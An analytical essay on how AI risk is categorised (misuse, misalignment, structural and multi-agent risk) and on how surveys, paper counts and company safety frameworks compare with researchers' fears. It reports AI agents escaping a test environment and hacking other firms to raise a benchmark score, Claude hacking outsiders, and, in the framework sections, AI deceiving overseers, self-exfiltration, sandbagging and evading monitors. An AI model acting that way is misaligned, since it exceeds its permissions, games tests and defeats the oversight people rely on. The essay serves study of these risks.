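In 2020, Andrew Critch, of the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had funded, and David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Montreal, published "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety", or ARCHES. ARCHES is a technical research agenda, organised partly by the numbers of people and machines involved, that examines how 29 possible directions for AI research could help humanity survive.

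Critch and Krueger described the use of AI as delegation from people to machines. They distinguished four cases by whether one or many human parties delegate to one or many AI systems. The simplest case is a person with one assistant. A company might run a thousand software agents, several governments might share one system, or many companies might each run their own systems in the same market. In each case, people have to understand the systems, instruct them, and keep control if the instructions fail.

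Most of the problems in the 2016 accident agenda involve the simplest case, in which a system such as the office robot has one designer and either does or doesn't follow that designer's wishes. Critch and Krueger thought researchers should work more on cases with many people and many systems, because a solution for one person and one machine doesn't settle what happens when people with different aims use it. They also thought technical work could reduce racing by making it possible for several groups to share control of a powerful system. Each group would then have less reason to fear that another would build it first.

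Even so, ARCHES treated "unsafe development races" as one of the social conditions that make a catastrophe more likely, rather than as a disaster in themselves. It listed them separately from the ways someone might release a dangerous system. In 2016 Karnofsky had also treated a race only as a cause of carelessness, but Critch and Krueger went further by asking what computer scientists could do about the races themselves.

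### A disaster that no one chose

Critch's 2021 essay "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" made a more vivid case for studying many systems together. In its main story, companies automate their management. Those that automate the most also work the fastest, and they find it easier to trade with one another than with companies that still wait for people to make decisions. They form what Critch called a "production web", which makes materials, machines and computers mainly for its own members. People own shares in these companies and grow rich on paper, but no longer understand what the companies do. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need to survive but machines don't, such as clean water and farmland.

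In another version, companies automate engineering before management, and the outcome is the same. Critch used the variations to argue that it may not matter much which companies are involved or in what order events happen. If one board insisted on keeping people in charge, its company would lose business and others would take its place. He called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends towards the same result whichever actors carry it out. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test, it would count as structural.

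Critch's story relies on companies that pursue production after it has stopped benefiting anyone, so the machines in it are arguably misaligned. Machines that served their owners properly would warn them that they were going to die of thirst and help them do something about it. But a warning would not be enough if each owner believed that the others would carry on. The owners would also need some way to stop together, and better alignment could help them reach an agreement but would not provide one by itself.

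There is some evidence that software can produce a result like this on a small scale. Economists led by Stephanie Assad studied German petrol stations whose price patterns suggested they had adopted automatic pricing. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted it, but not when only one had. The owners didn't need to meet or agree on a price. Higher petrol prices are far less serious than human extinction, but the study shows why testing one program alone can miss the harm.

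Critch also had a practical reason for researchers to study groups of systems. Companies have to make AI that follows its user's instructions to sell it, so they will pay for much of that work themselves. They have less reason to pay for research on how thousands of other companies' systems will affect everyone else. If he was right, funders looking for neglected problems should have given more attention to groups of systems. But a student could start research on a single system immediately, an advantage Karnofsky would have recognised.

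### The four-part list of 2023

Competition got its own heading in Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The three worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. They divided risks by cause into four groups:

| Heading | Kind of cause | Examples | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Engineered pandemics, propaganda, AI agents that someone releases on purpose | Limits on access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
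| AI race | Environmental or structural | Automated warfare, companies that put profit before safety | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | Leaks, theft of a model, managers who suppress concerns | Audits, several layers of defence, better information security |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Flawed goals, deception, AI that seeks power | Technical research on control |

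Hendrycks and colleagues split the old accident category into two. They used "accidental" for failures of organisations, which they compared with Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and "rogue AIs" for machines with flawed goals. Raji and Dobbe's complaint about Uber's safety culture, which had no place among the five problems of 2016, would fit easily under the heading for organisational failures.

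Hendrycks and colleagues described a race as pressure to use AI unsafely "despite this being in no one's best interest". They expected this pressure to affect armies as well as companies. In one of their scenarios, automated weapons respond to one another so quickly that an accident turns into a war before anyone can intervene. This is one of the two dangers that both earlier agendas had left out. They also warned that a country might risk everyone's extinction to avoid its own defeat, which corresponds to very high enmity in the 2013 model.

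The headings still overlap. Stealing a model is malicious, but the theft appears under organisational risks because better security would have stopped it. A research team that releases a biological model hoping to save lives appears under malicious use because someone else might turn the model into a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues separately discussed how the risks connect. Their four groups make most sense as a list of places to intervene, which is how they introduced them.

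It is less clear whether the new heading changed what researchers did. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that this overview was for a wide audience, unlike most of their work, which was for researchers who run experiments. They considered rogue AI more technical than the other three subjects and suggested research directions for it, but for the race they proposed laws and diplomacy. A machine learning student who read about the dangers of competition would still have found the suggested experiments in the section on rogue AI.

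### Risks from groups of AI systems

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems can work together for people's benefit, addressed the technical side in a February 2025 report, "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", by Lewis Hammond and dozens of other researchers. They distinguished three ways a group of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, the systems want the same thing but get in one another's way, like two cars that each expect the other to give way. In conflict, their goals differ and they do damage by fighting over them. In collusion, they cooperate when people don't want them to, as the petrol pricing programs may have done.

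The report also described seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Some concern the systems' circumstances, such as having information that others lack or being able to make promises that others believe. Another is selection pressure, in which competition spreads whichever systems get the best results, including ruthless ones. A third is that a group may have goals or abilities that none of its members has alone. These categories depend on the systems' incentives, so they apply whether or not a person intended harm. For example, a criminal could make two companies' agents collude, or the agents could learn to collude by themselves.

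The foundation, which began in 2021 with $15 million from the funder now called Macroscopic, already funded such research before the report came out. The report therefore gave an existing grant programme a clearer set of problems, and is weak evidence that a new category attracted new money. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues was about competition between AI developers, whereas the report by Hammond's group is mostly about what AI systems do after release.

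On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. This looks like collusion as the foundation's report defines it, and is plainly misalignment too. All the agents belonged to one company, so the incident doesn't support Critch's claim that separate, obedient systems could cause a disaster together.

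### Calls to slow down

By the time of that incident, developers had begun to talk about the race much as Armstrong and colleagues had. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. Within days, OpenAI floated an international body that could slow AI development, The Decoder reported. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing development. They said no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

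Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The 2013 model gives slightly more reason for hope, because its teams choose full precautions without any agreement when skill matters enough and enmity is low. Companies and governments may not be in that situation, and some of the people involved plainly don't think they are. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he added that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters", which, taken literally, is an enmity of at least 1.

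Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. He said some forms of coordination between companies would need government help because they raise legal difficulties. Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

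Developers who ask for restraint may be acting in their own interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that preserve the current ranking. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. These concerns are a good reason to have someone other than the companies set and check the proposed limits, though they don't make the limits themselves a bad idea.

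### The exchange over limits to capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November. They wanted developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

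OpenAI prefers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers also often use pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Developers can calculate either number after the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and use it to forecast how strong the finished model will be.

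Altman and Brockman argued that without common rules, careful companies would fall behind. They said OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Those details would let one company trust another to be careful.

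On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures. His main concern in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI builds ever better AI and people lose track of the process. He thought loss was useful for research but had three faults as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarised.

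One problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains in the second stage of training, when it practises tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

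Kaplan also thought developers could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. He thought a limit on only the first stage would lead companies to put more effort into the second, which he considered more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments in that second stage, and had evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan wanted developers to also track the abilities of finished models, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thought that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserved at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

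The exchange also tests the 2013 result about information. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams at the time were close to the safest case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. OpenAI and Anthropic have now shown each other records of their progress. In a hostile race, a company could use such a record to work out exactly how much caution it would have to give up to win. But no one can enforce a common limit without measurements, and the footnote about trust matters more here than the main result. The companies evidently still worry about giving away an advantage. When the evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment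 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Developers now treat competition as a safety problem in that they propose measures against it, which the agendas of 2016 and 2018 did not do. They still don't usually count it as a risk of its own. Amodei listed loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as the risks, and said a race could make them worse. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also credited competition with driving progress, giving people choices and helping to prevent a concentration of power. These benefits are a reasonable argument against merging all the teams into one.

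Treating competition as something that worsens other risks accounts for the disasters in the 2013 model, where a careless team builds a faulty machine, but it covers less of what worried Critch. OpenAI's first proposed limit depends on whether people can monitor their models. Every company in an early production web might pass that test, with obedient machines and complete records of what each one did.

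## What researchers feared and what they worked on

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers how an AI catastrophe would most likely come about. Their survey lets us compare what researchers feared with what they studied. If researchers took some dangers as seriously as the rest but hardly worked on them, something other than their beliefs about risk must have shaped their choice of work. The split between misuse and loss of control is one possible explanation.

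### Five scenarios

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers, mostly at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five (56%) replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was the cause.

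| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | Many systems accidentally learn to seek influence, and people lose all control over the future once the systems are capable enough |
| Easily measured goals | AI systems pursue what people can measure rather than what they care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence |
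| War | People fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without AI |
| Misuse | Someone intentionally uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |

The scenarios about influence-seeking and easily measured goals come from Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like". For misuse, the survey referred respondents to Karnofsky's 2016 blog post, so a category that a funder had used to plan its grants became an answer option in a survey of the field.

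War fits poorly into the split between misuse and loss of control. People fire the weapons deliberately, but Clarke, Carlier and Schuett kept war separate from misuse because AI's only role might be to make war more likely or more destructive. The nuclear deterrence crisis that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described would belong in the war category.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Each figure is the probability of that scenario if a catastrophe happens. A researcher who puts the chance of any AI catastrophe at 2% and one who puts it at 40% can both answer 10% for misuse, but the first then sees a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe from misuse and the second a 4% chance.

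The six medians add up to 82.5% at most. They need not add up to 100%, because each is the middle answer to one question, and the middle answers to different questions can come from different people. Suppose three researchers consider three scenarios, and each gives 80% to a different one and 10% to each of the other two. Each researcher's answers add up to 100%, but the median for every scenario is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. Similarly, the median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%, although their separate medians add up to 37.5% at most. Means are easier to add, and in a fuller draft of the results they were 49% for the three misalignment scenarios, 26% for war and misuse together, and 25% for "other".

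Respondents also disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person answered 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10% each. Answers were an average of 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario, compared with about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer. Few respondents were certain, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (complete certainty).

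Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "superintelligence". They may have found it less plausible, or come to think that something else would happen first, which would also lower a conditional estimate, since it has to fall if the others rise.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett noticed that researchers had given "superintelligence" far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, although its median estimate was about the same. Almost all of those scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years. Most of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" had no public write-up.

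The split between misuse and loss of control explains little of this imbalance. Christiano's scenarios, like "superintelligence", are about misalignment, yet they had also received less scrutiny. Age is a better explanation, since Bostrom's book came out in 2014 and Christiano's essay in 2019.

The survey had several weaknesses. Its organisers chose which organisations to include, so an expert on AI crime at a security company would probably not have received it. They asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so only people already interested in a scenario rated it. The scenarios could overlap. The definition of an AI catastrophe was also very broad, covering anything people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that people could have prevented by building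 a well-behaved AI. The organisers agreed that they should have been clearer, and said they would do many things differently another time.

Some respondents may also have softened their answers. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled giving honest probabilities in what appears to be the same survey, despite feeling uneasy that they might make the community "seem a bit weird".

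### Newer rankings

The broadest recent ranking comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24. They estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as usual and then if they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like rights or democracy.

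| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competition and the centralisation of power, which fit poorly into the two-way split, came out close to weapons and misalignment. Unlike misalignment, both were also among the five risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities", at the top, cuts across the split because Saeri and colleagues defined it as abilities that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure.

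Experts expected pragmatic measures to help more against competition than against the centralisation of power, although both risks started at similar levels. One expert thought the companies that build AI are also best placed to profit from it, which makes their advantage hard to reverse. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic measures" vague, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

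These percentages aren't comparable with those of 2020, because losing $100 billion is far less severe than human extinction and the 2025 experts were a more varied group, many of whom had volunteered. Only nine of those who named an employer worked at a leading AI company. Saeri and colleagues also warned that experts on a particular risk may be unusually worried about it. When all the experts were asked to pick their top three concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%.

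In a smaller survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting on existential risk rated whether their community should put more or fewer resources into each risk, on a scale from −2 to +2. A takeover by people using AI, such as a permanent dictatorship, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. A takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected this later leaned towards less. When respondents could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked behind advocacy and policy.

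They may have feared misalignment just as much, since someone can think a danger is the worst and still think enough people are working on it. One commenter pointed out that the question was also ambiguous, because some people may have wanted more of everything while others assumed a fixed budget. The same commenter complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos promoting work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos.

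A dictator who uses obedient AI to take power is misusing it by the usual definition, so the two-way split already covered the subject these leaders most wanted to expand. Work on misuse had focused on criminals and terrorists and paid less attention to people who might already control an AI company or a government.

Safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* still most often described disaster as a takeover by unaligned AI. Some instead emphasised instability, extreme inequality or the collapse of human institutions. When the interviewers asked how to prevent a disaster, technical solutions were among the main answers.

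### A genealogy of the field

In 2026, one researcher published a genealogy of AI safety built from 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as a paper, a grant or the founding of an organisation. Each event has a source, a year and a research direction. The researcher grouped the directions into families and compared each family's share of events over time. "Foundations and strategy" fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%.

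Strategy work's fall from 67% to 6% of events is less dramatic than it looks. The compiler found only nine events for the first period, so 67% is six of them. The last period has at least 82, and 6% of 82 is about five, in two and a half years instead of nine. On these figures, the share fell because other work grew, not because strategy work shrank. The comparison is shaky, though, because the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly and warned that the totals partly reflect this. The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's turn from technical research to communications and policy in the same year, are firmer evidence of decline.

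"Foundations and strategy" includes broad thinking about humanity's future, mathematical theories of ideal agents, and methods for teaching machines human values. The last two are mostly ways to prevent accidents, so the category isn't equivalent to structural risk. Governance, which belongs to a different family, accounted for 26 of the 82 events in the last period that did not involve money. The shift from strategy to technical work therefore doesn't show that researchers lost interest in how states and companies behave.

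The compiler also counted preprints, which researchers post before formal publication. The number about AI safety rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Over the same years, the number found in a separate search for papers on learning from human feedback and related methods rose from 25 to 1,777. Most of the growth in this second group probably has little to do with anyone's fears, because companies now use these methods to make ordinary chatbots helpful.

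### What AI companies published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Their report, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, puts each paper in the one category that fits it best. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 10 about robustness and 9 about testing for dangerous abilities. None was about making interactions between AI systems safe, although DeepMind had published other research on such interactions.

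The two-way split determined what Delaney and colleagues counted. They included only research on building systems unlikely to pose "large-scale misuse or accident risks", and left out work on the wider conditions in which people use AI. But they consulted Critch and Krueger's agenda, among others, and looked for papers on groups of AI systems, so their definition doesn't explain why they found none.

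Delaney and colleagues thought incentives might explain it. A company has reason to do safety research if it improves the company's reputation, helps it comply with regulations or makes its products more useful, as learning from human feedback does. Like Critch, they saw less reason for companies to study groups of systems, and didn't expect this to change much. They could count only published papers, though, and companies may keep safety research private so that rivals or attackers can't use it.

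*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered a larger set of 1,178 papers from five companies and six universities up to March 2025. It found that the companies were increasingly concentrating on alignment and on testing models before release.

### Conference papers and staff

The most recent comparable count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract. The model labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety and sorted those into 17 subjects, some of which are combined here. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

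| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards | 783 | 34% |
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring and deception | 142 | 6% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 2% |
| Policy, governance, strategy and forecasting | 34 | 1% |
| Everything else | 46 | 2% |

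Misuse is fairly well represented in this count. A third of the papers are about attacks on AI systems and defences against them, although many of those defences would also help against accidents. Only three papers are mainly about biological risks, perhaps because biosecurity researchers publish elsewhere.

The figure for policy and governance is low partly for the same reason, since these are machine learning conferences. The compilers also classed "ethics & fairness" separately from safety, so a paper on discrimination in hiring wouldn't normally appear in the table. Amodei and his co-authors drew much the same boundary in 2016.

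Governance looks very different when measured by staff numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. It listed only 11 of 645 technical staff, just under 2%, in groups devoted to alignment among multiple AI systems. Multi-agent safety had about the same share of conference papers.

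The staff figures are rough. The compiler assigned whole organisations to single categories, so all 40 of Anthropic's technical safety staff count as working on interpretability. Apart Research appears twice. Readers pointed out that the lists missed many academics and Chinese institutes. One also asked whether the figures covered misuse and gradual disempowerment as well as misalignment. The compiler replied that the technical work covered various risks "including misalignment and misuse", but didn't mention gradual disempowerment.

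### Comparing fear with effort

In 2020, researchers gave about half of their probability to misalignment. The subjects most closely associated with it, interpretability, alignment training and scalable oversight, make up 55% of the conference papers. Research matched researchers' fears less closely for risks outside misuse and loss of control. The median probabilities were at least 10% for war and 20% for "other", but multi-agent safety, policy and strategy together account for about 3% of papers.

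That comparison is only approximate. The counts are by method, while the survey was about causes of disaster, and one method can help with several causes. Interpretability, for example, might expose a model that is deceiving its developers, or one that somebody has secretly trained to help with a coup. The papers and the survey answers also come largely from different people. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve had a clear connection to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list. Most of the other authors were probably never part of the community that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed, and may not share its fears.

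Researchers can also have good reasons to work on something other than what they fear most. A machine learning researcher who thinks war is the greatest danger may know nothing about diplomacy but be able to improve a monitoring tool. Skills, incentives and tractability have to be ruled out as explanations before this mismatch counts as evidence that the split between misuse and loss of control influenced research agendas.

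Multi-agent safety is the best candidate for such a gap. It is a technical subject, machine learning conferences accept papers on it, and Critch and Krueger had called for more work on it in 2020. Weak commercial incentives could explain why companies published nothing on it, but they explain less about universities. Researchers who learned to think of an accident as a single system failing its designer might well have overlooked multi-agent safety.

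Some subjects that are plainly about misalignment are even rarer at these conferences than multi-agent safety. Nine papers were on controlling models that might be untrustworthy, and five were on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them. Both subjects are fairly new, and much of the work on them appears outside the main conferences. Multi-agent safety may have been held back by falling outside the split between misuse and loss of control, but subjects within the split can be just as rare. Reviews of rejected grant applications and conference submissions would be better evidence than counts of published papers, because they would record whether reviewers turned down multi-agent work for not being "safety".

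## How AI companies wrote the split into their safety frameworks

AI companies have published their reasons for leaving some risks out of their plans, which conference reviewers and grant panels seldom do. Google DeepMind explained its reasons in detail in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which described how the company meant to prevent harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does at least as well as 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.) The lead author, Rohin Shah, had argued with Krueger about whether the word "structural" excuses people. His 29 co-authors included Allan Dafoe, who had helped to propose the structural perspective in 2019.

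### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues grouped risks by what a developer could do about them. Stopping a malicious person takes different tools from restraining a malicious program, so they put these in separate areas. They defined four:

- **Misuse:** a user tells the AI to do something harmful, against the developer's wishes. For example, a hacker gets its help to attack a water or power supply.
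- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend. It might give confident answers that it knows are wrong but that its human overseers can't fault.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI running a power grid might burn out a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interactions of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

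Google DeepMind's 2025 paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but describes these areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself, and the developer would then need safeguards against both misuse and misalignment.

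This scheme divides the old accident category by what the AI knows. The 2016 cleaning robot makes a mistake if it washes an office cat with soap, but it is misaligned if it closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess, at least if it knows in some sense that its designers wanted a clean office. Shah and colleagues used "know" broadly enough to include biases that a model picks up in training and follows by something like instinct.

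The definitions of misuse and misalignment both depend on the developer's intention, so neither covers a case where a company's executives order an obedient model to help them seize power. The executives are the developer, so they aren't defying its intention, and the model is doing what they want. The risk isn't structural either, since stopping the executives would prevent it. This is a form of human takeover, the problem that AI safety leaders in 2026 most wanted more people to work on.

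### Why the plan left out mistakes and structural risks

Shah and colleagues planned only for misuse and misalignment. They left out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes it extremely rare for human error to cause harm on the scale they had in mind, and they expected it to work for AI too. They briefly suggested four ways to reduce mistakes: making AI more capable, keeping it out of extreme-stakes situations, checking its actions with a separate safety system before they take effect, and releasing it in stages.

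This is reasonable if companies do the ordinary engineering. Uber's managers had ordinary ways to check on their test drivers but rarely used them. People can also dispute whether a failure was a mistake or misalignment once something has gone wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduced a list of complaints from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including one about incidents in which Anthropic's model Claude had hacked outsiders. Calvin wrote that Anthropic had told Congress to see them as the result of a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and had later walked this back. The first explanation was more comfortable because ordinary engineering can fix a misconfiguration.

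The plan leaves out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution and many need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't supply. Shah and colleagues thought some of their technical work would help anyway. For instance, if developers can train a model towards any target they choose, regulators can require targets that would be hard to write as exact rules.

Institutions are slow to build, and Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so they preferred remedies that engineers could quickly add to existing training methods. For similar reasons, they concentrated on abilities they could foresee and left the new dangers of superintelligence, with which the subject began, to later research.

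A footnote in the plan classified as structural most of the harms that Critch and Krueger had feared when many people use many AI systems. This left out much of multi-agent safety, which counts of research papers had shown to be neglected. The stated reasons for the exclusion don't fit some of that work well. A company can test whether its own agents collude without a new institution, for example, and Hammond's group had published a long list of such problems two months earlier. Karnofsky had similarly judged "other risks" as a group in 2016, using job losses as the example. Researchers could still work on the subjects that the plan left out.

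### Two research programmes

For misuse, Shah and colleagues first ask whether a model can do serious harm. Researchers imagine how an attacker might use it, write tasks that stand in for the dangerous steps, and see how well the model does. If the model fails, the company can argue that misuse is implausible and release it without special safeguards. If the model succeeds, the company trains it to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious users, limits access to people it has vetted, and protects the model from theft. The company might also help defenders, for example by using AI to fix weaknesses in important software before criminals find them.

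A team then attacks the safeguards. Real criminals may try much harder than employees, so the company gives the team advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. Shah and colleagues wanted the results to go into a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. For misuse, the company can argue either that the model can't do harm or that determined attackers fail to get past the safeguards.

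Research on misalignment starts with supervision. People can't easily judge work that is better than their own, so Shah and colleagues wanted AI systems to help them find its faults. Developers would use these better judgements to train the model, and look for the situations in which it most needs them. In case this training fails, they would also treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. Developers have to be careful about training the model on the monitor's findings, because it might learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

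The misuse and loss-of-control programmes both use monitoring and access limits, to guard against users in the first case and the model itself in the second. They differ mostly in training. Teaching a model to refuse to help someone build a bomb is a fairly well-defined task, but there is no agreed test for whether a model has the goals its developers intended.

The two programmes also had different standing inside DeepMind. Shah and colleagues wrote that DeepMind put its misuse strategy into practice through its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out what the company must do when a model reaches certain abilities, but they described its misalignment strategy mainly as research.

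### The thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The table compares those first versions with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and DeepMind's September 2025 version. It groups the thresholds by the main harm each is meant to prevent.

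| Ability | Group | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Misuse | Both versions | Both versions | Both versions |
| Cyberattacks | Misuse | No threshold | Both versions | Both versions |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Misuse | No threshold | First only | Later only |
| Acting autonomously | Loss of control | First only | First only | First only |
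| Sabotage or evading oversight | Loss of control | Later only | No threshold | Later only |
| Automating AI research | Neither | Later only | Later only | Both versions |

Weapons are the most settled subject in these frameworks. Anthropic now has two thresholds for them. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make a known kind of weapon. It reaches the second if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to design a new kind.

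All three companies started with a threshold for autonomy and later replaced it with something narrower. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy applied stricter safeguards to models that could help with weapons or do research and development by themselves. In 2025 OpenAI moved long-range autonomy to a list of five "research categories", which did not yet meet its criteria for a threshold. Three others also concerned loss of control: self-replication, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The fifth was nuclear and radiological weapons.

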